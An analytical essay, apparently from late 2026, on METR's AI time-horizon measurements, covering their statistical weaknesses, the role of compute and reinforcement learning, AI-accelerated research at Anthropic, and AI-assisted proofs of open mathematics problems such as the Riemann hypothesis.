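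Counting failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, but this hardly affects the growth rate. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest's by 47%, that would add only a fifth of a doubling to a series that spans more than ten doublings.

### Errors that change the growth rate

METR argues that even errors that vary with task length would barely change the growth rate, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the length estimates were correct for the shortest tasks and double the true length for the longest, with the error growing evenly in between, the true range would be 12.3 doublings. Measured growth of 10x a year across the whole range would then really be 8.4x.

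Errors in measured task length distort a recent trend more than a long-term one, because a recent trend depends on the longest tasks. Even random errors cause a problem, since the tasks that look longest will include many whose length was overestimated. For most of the longest tasks, METR uses its researchers' estimates instead of timings. These estimates are noisier than the timing of a single attempt, and 80% of them are accurate to within a factor of four.

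METR estimated the effect of noise in the task lengths by adding more noise, measuring how far the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the leading models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, though any reduction from zero to 60% was plausible. If only the newest model's horizon were cut by 30%, growth of 10x over one year would become 7x. In a cruder check, limiting every task to eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

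ErnestScribbler could not test whether harder tasks had stronger baseliners. If they did, the bias would have the opposite effect. Long tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, and true growth would be faster than measured.

METR found similar growth in several fields, which might suggest that the rate doesn't depend on flaws in any one set of human times. Witkin disputed this in a comment at Transformer, writing that many of the other tests rely on guessed human times and that the leading labs train their models aggressively for all of them. Such training could indeed speed up measured progress on all the tests at once. The guessed times are a smaller problem for the comparison unless the guesses err in the same direction as tasks get longer, which seems unlikely across programming, science questions and web browsing.

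### Comparing models with people's reliability

METR's baseliners also failed more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed 50% success rate is therefore the wrong standard for judging whether AI has reached human level. If METR's human success curve continued, people would complete about 3% of month-long tasks. The post proposes defining a model's horizon as the longest task length at which it is more reliable than the baseliners. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours.

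By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months (80x growth a year), while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months (3.4x a year) over the same period.

The comparison with people is sensible, but this growth rate has little to do with the length of tasks models can handle. The point where the model's curve crosses the human one depends on the difference between their slopes, and when the slopes are close, a tiny change in either moves it a long way. Suppose people succeed 50% of the time at 1.5 hours and 22% at 16 hours, roughly as METR's baseliners did, which gives a slope of 0.37. A model with a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.6 crosses their curve at about 9 hours. If its slope falls to 0.45 and its 50% horizon stays the same, it crosses at about 76 hours. That change makes its horizon eight times longer by the new measure, but it also makes the model less reliable on every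 task shorter than 3 hours and reduces its 80% horizon from 36 minutes to 21.

Human reliability is also the weakest part of METR's data. The crossing point depends directly on the failed attempts that METR discards when it computes task lengths. The measure broke down once Opus 4.5 roughly matched the baseliners' slope. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from the resulting horizon, which is more than 800,000 years. The proposal's author agreed that the horizons are very sensitive to the human baseline, and said the main purpose was to warn against treating trends at a fixed success rate as a direct measure of progress toward human level.

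## What has driven the growth

The oldest explanation for longer time horizons is growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Whitfill and co-authors found that training compute had grown 3x to 4x a year and that horizons had grown at about the same rate, which fits METR's figure of 3.6x a year since 2019. Since 2024, however, horizons have grown about tenfold a year. Compute growth of 3.5x a year is 1.8 doublings, while tenfold horizon growth is 3.3 doublings. If doubling compute still doubles the horizon, compute growth at that rate explains only a little over half of the recent growth in horizons.

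Growth in compute may explain less of the increase in task length than the correlation between the two suggests. AI companies were also improving their training methods over the same period, and any two quantities that grow at steady rates will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Compute and task length would correlate just as closely if better methods had caused half the increase.

Something besides compute seems to have changed in 2024. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

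### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then turn it into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to each practice problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes reasoning like that in the solutions with correct answers more likely, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning for the model to copy.

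This method requires an easy and reliable way to check answers, which mathematics and coding both have. A program can compare an AIME answer with the correct whole number, or run code against a set of tests. METR's automatically scored tasks also suit this kind of training, but there is no comparable check for a legal strategy or a research plan.

The model also has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 47% if the model solves a problem 1% of the time, but only 6% if it solves it 0.1% of the time. As the model improves, some harder problems therefore become useful for training.

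Reinforcement learning on final answers takes more compute as tasks get longer. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, but in this kind of training it gets feedback only once per attempt. If a task ten times as long takes ten times as many tokens, each piece of feedback requires about ten times as much compute.

### Ord and Greenblatt on longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at greater length, which adds to the cost of each use. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) attributes most of the gain from reasoning models to this extra length. "Inference" means running a model after training.

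Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. The reasoning model's scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. He extended this line back to the number of tokens the older model used. At that length, the gap between the line and the older model's score is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

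| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME exams | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers, so it cost about 30 times as much. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. They measured the effect of training by switching off the model's hidden reasoning, but Ord points out that the model's answers were still about twice as long as the older model's.

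These shares show how much of the gain users have to pay for with every answer, not what either cause would have achieved alone. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, because models learn that skill through reinforcement learning. Ord's figures also come from a single pair of models, and he considers it more important to study the changes between successive generations of reasoning models.

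If scores rise only with the logarithm of spending, progress that depends on longer reasoning soon becomes too expensive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes that most of the recent progress depends on longer reasoning. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he argues that models cost more per task partly because they now do longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. The relevant measure is the model's cost as a share of the human cost.

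If a person earns $80 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $4, the model costs 5% as much as the person. If a newer model does a ten-hour task for $40, it still costs 5% as much, so cost doesn't prevent another tenfold increase in task length. If the ten-hour task costs $400, the model costs 50% as much, and another tenfold increase in length with the same hundredfold rise in cost would make it five times as expensive as the person.

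Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise in proportion to task length up to a point, after which extra spending helps less and less. Better models extend the proportional range. He suspects most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though he thinks the IMO gold medals probably relied partly on using much more compute relative to human cost. His curves illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence that this happened.

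Ord and Greenblatt can both be right, because their arguments mostly concern different steps. The two models Ord compared answered the same questions, so the human cost was fixed and the model's cost as a share of it rose about 30-fold. This supports his account of the first step, from ordinary to reasoning models. Greenblatt's argument is about later progress, which Ord's data don't cover. A 30-fold rise can also be affordable if the starting cost is tiny. An AIME answer that goes from 1 cent to 30 cents is still far cheaper than 12 minutes of a strong contestant's time.

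A commenter on Redwood Research's post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every 2.5 months, the model's cost as a percentage of the human cost grows 2.8x a year, and would rise from 5% to 100% in about three years. If both double at the same rate, the percentage stays constant and the trend can continue without making AI less competitive.

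### Whether reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost

Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute compared with pre-training, so companies could expand it much faster than training as a whole. Ord notes that they could scale it up by a factor of 10 or 100 before total training compute doubled. But this can happen only once. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of training compute, its share can grow fiftyfold before it reaches half. The share can then at most double, and after that reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute.

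On this argument, growth since 2024 combines the old trend with a one-off catch-up, and should return to about 3x a year in 2026 or 2027. After two years of tenfold growth, horizons would remain about nine times longer than the old trend predicted.

Reinforcement learning may already be near this limit. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, dprkay (2026) writes that reinforcement learning's share of training compute seems "very high now and maybe impossible to double again". The doubling time across TH1.1 and TH2 tasks is still about 3.6 months, so the horizon data for 2026 show no clear slowdown, but they don't rule one out. Two years of tenfold growth followed by one year at 3.3x would average 6.9x a year, about the low end of what METR's data allow.

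Growth could also stay fast because something else takes over from reinforcement learning. The main candidate is AI's own contribution to AI research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied this contribution at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main measurement is of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than of time horizons. The index combines results from many tests into one score.

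Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic had reported 1.7x shortly before METR reported its figure. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

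METR finds such a large acceleration surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

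Infobae reports METR's rough estimate of AI's share as 80%, again with great uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and does not yet do much of the work on its own.

The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Large productivity gains for individuals can also lead to much smaller gains for the company. If half the time needed to improve a model is spent waiting for experiments to run, and people do the other half 12 times as fast, progress speeds up only 1.8x.

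Other estimates of productivity vary too. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4x to 2x. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

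Outsiders can check very little of METR's assessment. METR's report is about 100 pages long, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

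In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version of that report, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, as KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

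### Skeptical readings of the Anthropic data

METR lists several reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI progress may be unusually fast. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look high by comparison. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. But METR also points to signs that some growth rates have risen further and that AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

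Much of the apparent acceleration may have been a single jump. Among publicly released models, Claude Mythos Preview stands well above the earlier trend, and the rate of progress otherwise looks much the same as before. thezvi accepts that this was a reasonable reading of the public models but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out.

The size of the jump supports this reply. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 AECI points above its earlier trend, which rose by about 14 points a year, so the jump is worth about five months of progress at the old rate. Adding it to a year of otherwise unchanged growth would make that year's growth about 1.4 times the old rate, well short of 1.9 times.

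A jump combined with a smaller acceleration fits much better. When dprkay replotted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the new trend started ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. dprkay guesses that the speed-up was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently, but the error bars are wide enough that the pattern could be noise.

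The difference between a one-time jump and a steeper trend matters for extrapolation, because only the steeper trend keeps adding to progress every year. dprkay points out that steady growth in AECI corresponds to exponential growth in horizons. If that relationship held exactly, a trend 1.9 times as steep would raise yearly growth in horizons from tenfold to about 80-fold. METR's horizon series shows nothing close to that, but it may not include the unreleased models that make AECI rise so steeply, and METR has few tasks long enough to measure those models.

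## Mathematics problems harder than the Olympiad

Wei's sequence reached 100 minutes with the IMO gold medals of July 2025. At tenfold a year, it would reach 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) by July 2026, 10,000 minutes (about a working month) by July 2027 and 100,000 minutes (most of a working year) by July 2028. No major exam gives contestants 17 hours for one problem, so testing these steps requires research mathematics, where people rarely record how long a proof took. By late 2026, AI systems had also helped to prove theorems that nobody had proved before, which have no human completion time.

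### The step to 1,000 minutes

Later Olympiads can't test this step because their problems take about as long as the 2025 problems. A model that solves all six problems is more reliable than one that solves five, but it may still fail at anything that takes a person two days.

Project Euler is a better test because it records how long people take to solve its problems. If the horizon was 100 minutes in July 2025, tenfold yearly growth would have brought it to 7.7 hours by March 2026. Holmes and Schmitt estimated 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 that month, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.1 hours that includes the projection. At the growth rate they found, 29x a year, the horizon would have reached about 13 hours by July 2026, roughly in line with the 16.7 hours that tenfold growth would give. However, the models could run code, which Olympiad contestants can't.

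AI has also progressed quickly on harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 models were solving problems meant only for top human experts. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to saturation in September 2026. If all the problems are equally long, this rise implies a growth rate for the time horizon even without data on how long the problems take humans. At METR's usual slope of 0.6, going from 5% to 90% takes 8.6 doublings of the horizon, or about 160x a year. At a slope of 1.2, it takes half as many doublings, or 13x a year. The rise is therefore consistent with tenfold yearly growth or something much faster. Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026, so the early and late scores don't cover quite the same problems.

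The First Proof project uses problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had found short proofs but never published them, so no model could have memorized one. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. Seven problems received at least one passing grade, according to Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*. If the four systems were equally good and their successes independent, each would have solved 26% of the problems. Systems tend to succeed on the same problems, so the true figure for a single system is probably between 26% and 70%. These problems may therefore be close to the length of current 50% horizons. The contributors could make them a test of the 1,000-minute step by publishing how long each proof took them.

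### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists 1,217 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. The problems vary enormously in difficulty. Bloom writes that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to a well-known technique, but a few were famous in their fields. One of these was the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May.

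For a new benchmark, Bloom picked 68 conjectures covering the 65 open problems that seemed to him hardest and most interesting. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also used. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has no human help or internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 papers.

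Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Astra's solutions took 15 and 16 hours, but these are the model's working times and are not comparable to the 17 hours of human time in the projection.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups, and Astra solved three more.

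| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

More attempts raised the share of solved problems only from 3% to 7%, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra made another 172 attempts on the remaining problems without solving any. Similarly, a model nearly always passes some of METR's software tasks and nearly always fails others that look equally hard.

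These scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. A model could find a correct argument for $50 and then run out of budget while translating it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

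By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Solving a quarter of the list in about two months is remarkable progress on problems that had resisted specialists for decades. But the total includes everyone's attempts at any cost and is still well below half the list.

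### AI work on famous open problems

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Work on all ten had stalled at least ten years earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs, but none had been peer reviewed. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

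In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's paper describes itself as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). By December, people had not verified the solution as confidently as the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

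OpenAI followed this in October with 722 manuscripts, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts as 706 significant results. The most striking concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its usual estimate. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI claimed the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8, which would also mean that none has a real part below 1/8, because the zeros are symmetric about 1/2.

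The 7/8 proof is 199 pages long. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October manuscripts, lists its Lean version as written by an AI agent and unreviewed. OpenAI also published a proof of a weaker bound, 11/12, after people edited it for readability. Alexander Dunn, a mathematician whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said in October that he believed the 11/12 proof was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reported that neither manuscript was known to have completed peer review as of 29 October.

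On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The same method covers the generalized hypothesis, which extends the claim to a wider family of functions. That day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which nobody outside their team had yet checked, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

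Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. By his account, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. The argument derives from Stepanov's proof of an analogous hypothesis, which uses functions that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, but the simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the chain's length. Claude seems to have supplied much of the proof, though Alpöge chose the direction. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and acknowledged that he had limited mastery of some of the mathematics.

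The evidence that the proof is correct is strong. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean FRO (the non-profit that develops Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative (named for Lean's mathematical library) certified the statement and the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. Separate proof checkers then accepted the proof, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no error. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that different programmers have written versions of Lean's core checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

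Mathematicians do not yet fully understand the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked by computer, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Claude wrote all of its code under human direction, and no mathematician had read all of it when ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reported on it. Rubinstein's written explanation of the ideas, produced with AI help, is 265 pages long and incomplete. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

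### Why an unsolved problem has no completion time

METR bases a task's length on the times of the people who succeed at it, so this method gives no length for a problem nobody has solved. The 167 years between Riemann's paper and Alpöge's announcement can't be used instead, because they measure the age of the question rather than the time anyone needed to answer it.

Failed attempts at a problem give at best a lower bound on the time needed to solve it. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians each spend a working year on a problem and fail, and each year of work is equally likely to succeed, whoever does it. If a proof took 333 years of work on average, the chance that all 1,000 would fail is exp(−1,000/333), or 5%. The average is therefore probably longer than 333 years. Even this lower bound is many times longer than a career, so it can't be the time a skilled person needs.

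This calculation also depends on the false assumption that the attempts are independent. Mathematicians of one generation share tools and tend to overlook the same ideas, so a thousand failures may amount to only a few independent attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solvable with a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Someone who happened to try that change might solve the problem in only a week.

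The time needed also depends on what others have already published. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. A mathematician who started on the hypothesis the next day had an easier task than one who had started a week earlier, although the statement to prove was the same.

*Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Alessandro Masullo, who released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge, had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI. This is the closest thing to a measure of how long the problem would take a human. At 2,000 hours a year, 12 years is 24,000 hours, or 1.44 million minutes. With tenfold growth per year, the horizon would reach that length in September 2029. If it had instead reached that length with the November 2026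 proof, it would have grown about 1,300x a year since the 2025 IMO.

That rate is not credible. Masullo's draft is unfinished, he may well have spent much of those 12 years on other work, and Claude had an expert directing it. More importantly, one success does not establish a 50% success rate. Tenfold growth puts the horizon at about 36 hours in November 2026. METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, extended far beyond any data, gives a model with that horizon about a one in 280 chance of completing a 24,000-hour task. A company that tried several hundred such problems should then expect a success or two even if the horizon were on trend. With a slope of 1, the chance is about one in 12,000, and a success would be much stronger evidence of faster growth. Estimating a growth rate from the proof therefore requires knowing both the slope and the number of attempts.

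AI companies rarely disclose how many problems their models tried, so Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI got its ten August results by letting Astra try a larger batch of open problems. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, later proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces, which suggests that the date of a first proof depends partly on when someone first gives a model the problem.

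One of the few attempts for which the number of problems tried is known had a low success rate. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in one Lean collection, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. At that rate, a company could try all 652 unsolved problems in Bloom's catalog and announce 16 solutions, and readers who saw only the announcements would not know that it had failed on more than 600.

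Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. That is a good reason to take the proof seriously as evidence of ability. But when Claude was previously asked to resolve the full hypothesis, it found only a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic published in August. One problem with at least one failure and one assisted success isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

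### Possible substitutes for human time

Before any model attempts a problem, experts could estimate how long it would take to solve. METR already does this for long software tasks, where it can compare some estimates with measured times. Open problems have no measured times, and recent forecasts suggest that intuition about them is poor. Thirty-five days before Alpöge's announcement, Tao suggested that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. These forecasts were of dates rather than working hours, but estimating either requires judging how far existing methods are from a proof.

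Mathematicians can probably judge a problem's importance more reliably. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a separate set of open problems, sorted into tiers of significance with the help of an editorial board. But an important problem can turn out to be easy, and significance has no unit, so it can't support a claim of tenfold growth. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in that set have no solution of the kind it asks for, so no amount of human time would be enough to solve them.

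Researchers could at least observe real completions by giving strong mathematicians a known theorem from outside their specialty, forbidding them to look it up and timing how long they take to prove it. These mathematicians would have a big advantage over the theorem's discoverers because they would know that a proof exists. Two of the five Erdős conjectures that Astra resolved turned out to be false, so a mathematician who tried to prove them would have wasted the effort. Textbooks may also have made the key idea familiar since the theorem's discovery, and a model may have memorized the whole proof.

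First Proof's unpublished theorems avoid the memorization problem, and the time mathematicians took to prove them could serve as the human times. However, mathematicians can contribute only problems they managed to solve. If they gave up on others that looked equally hard, the recorded times would be too short, which is the same bias METR gets from discarding failed attempts. Timing other mathematicians on these problems would be slow and expensive. At the 10,000-minute step, each attempt would take a mathematician a month, and many attempts would fail.

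Proof length is easier to measure but a much worse guide. According to thezvi, Anthropic cut its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in five days, a factor of about 230, though the theorem was the same.

Another option is to infer a problem's length from how often models solve it. If Astra's horizon were 17 hours and the slope 0.6, its 3% success rate on the Erdős set would imply a typical length of about 950 hours, or roughly half a working year. A slope of 0.4 would imply about four working years. This method is also circular as a test of the trend, because the lengths used to measure the horizon would themselves be calculated from it.

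A fixed list of open problems can measure progress without using minutes. Epoch AI can run each new model on the same 68 conjectures with the same budget and leave out any whose solutions the model might have seen in training. That would show clearly whether models are improving, but the result would be another percentage score with no fixed relation to 100 minutes at the IMO. Such scores can also fail to reflect the most celebrated results. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, METR has pointed out that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much even as Millennium problems are being solved.

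## From test tasks to ordinary work

Researchers measure horizons in software and mathematics on tasks that a program or answer key can check. Much ordinary work can't be checked this way, and the evidence so far suggests that AI models' horizons on it are several times shorter. It is less clear whether those horizons also grow more slowly. The best data, from OpenAI's own research tasks, fit yearly growth anywhere from 1.5x to more than 10x, depending on the success level chosen and the curve fitted.

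### How METR's tasks differ from real ones

METR's 2025 paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, and Witkin quotes this list in his critique. Programs score all the tasks, which restricts the form a solution can take and reduces the need for judgment. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few.

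HCAST's developers described similar limits, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Their instructions are unambiguous and need little background, whereas an engineer's usual tasks depend on context that is hard to summarize. For example, a test task might specify the format for some data files, while a programmer at a company may first have to find out which format the client uses. Lee adds that goals at work often change partway through a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

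A solution can also pass an automatic test without being acceptable. METR later found that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench repairs that passed the tests, and emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* treats this result as a caution. If maintainers rejected half of the passing repairs at every length, even a model that passed every test would produce acceptable work only half the time. A model's 50% horizon for acceptable repairs would then be close to zero, however long its horizon on the tests. The reviewer expects that within five years models will complete month-long tasks half the time if there is a reliable way to check the answer, but doubts that most software work has one.

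These differences would slow growth only if models learned to cope with real conditions more slowly than they learned to solve tidy tasks. That is plausible, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Second Thoughts makes a similar point by comparing manufacturing costs, which fall as production grows but have fallen more slowly for wind turbines than for transistors.

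### Messier tasks

METR tested part of this by rating its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the solver works. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length. But success rates on the messier tasks rose about as fast as on the less messy ones and showed no sign of a plateau.

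The result covers only a narrow range of messiness. Second Thoughts points out that the tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas METR put writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. METR therefore showed that a little messiness doesn't slow progress much, but it had no tasks messy enough to test whether a lot of it does.

Witkin argues that METR should have led with the results for the messier half, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. He is right that these tasks are closer to real engineering, but the 30% figure reflects the tasks' length as well as their messiness, and it describes models from early 2025 and before. At METR's usual slope, going from 30% to 50% takes 1.4 doublings of the horizon, or about five months at tenfold growth a year if messiness doesn't slow progress. A low score at one date is therefore much weaker evidence against the trend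 than slow improvement would be.

Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs. In 12 of 31 runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often than GPT-4, in 16 runs compared with 8, though the tasks it failed were harder. Models still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information, both of which are common in ordinary work.

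### Tasks that need judgment

In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that rely on judgment and bear on whether AI could take over AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's employees considered none of these evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, the title of the update, by Kinniment and colleagues, states that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

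A complete lack of useful designs is striking, but how much it shows depends on how many designs were scored. If researchers scored ten and found none useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 designs, the limit would be 3%. Many evaluations that people propose are also of little use, so a fair comparison would have the same researchers score human and AI designs without knowing who wrote them.

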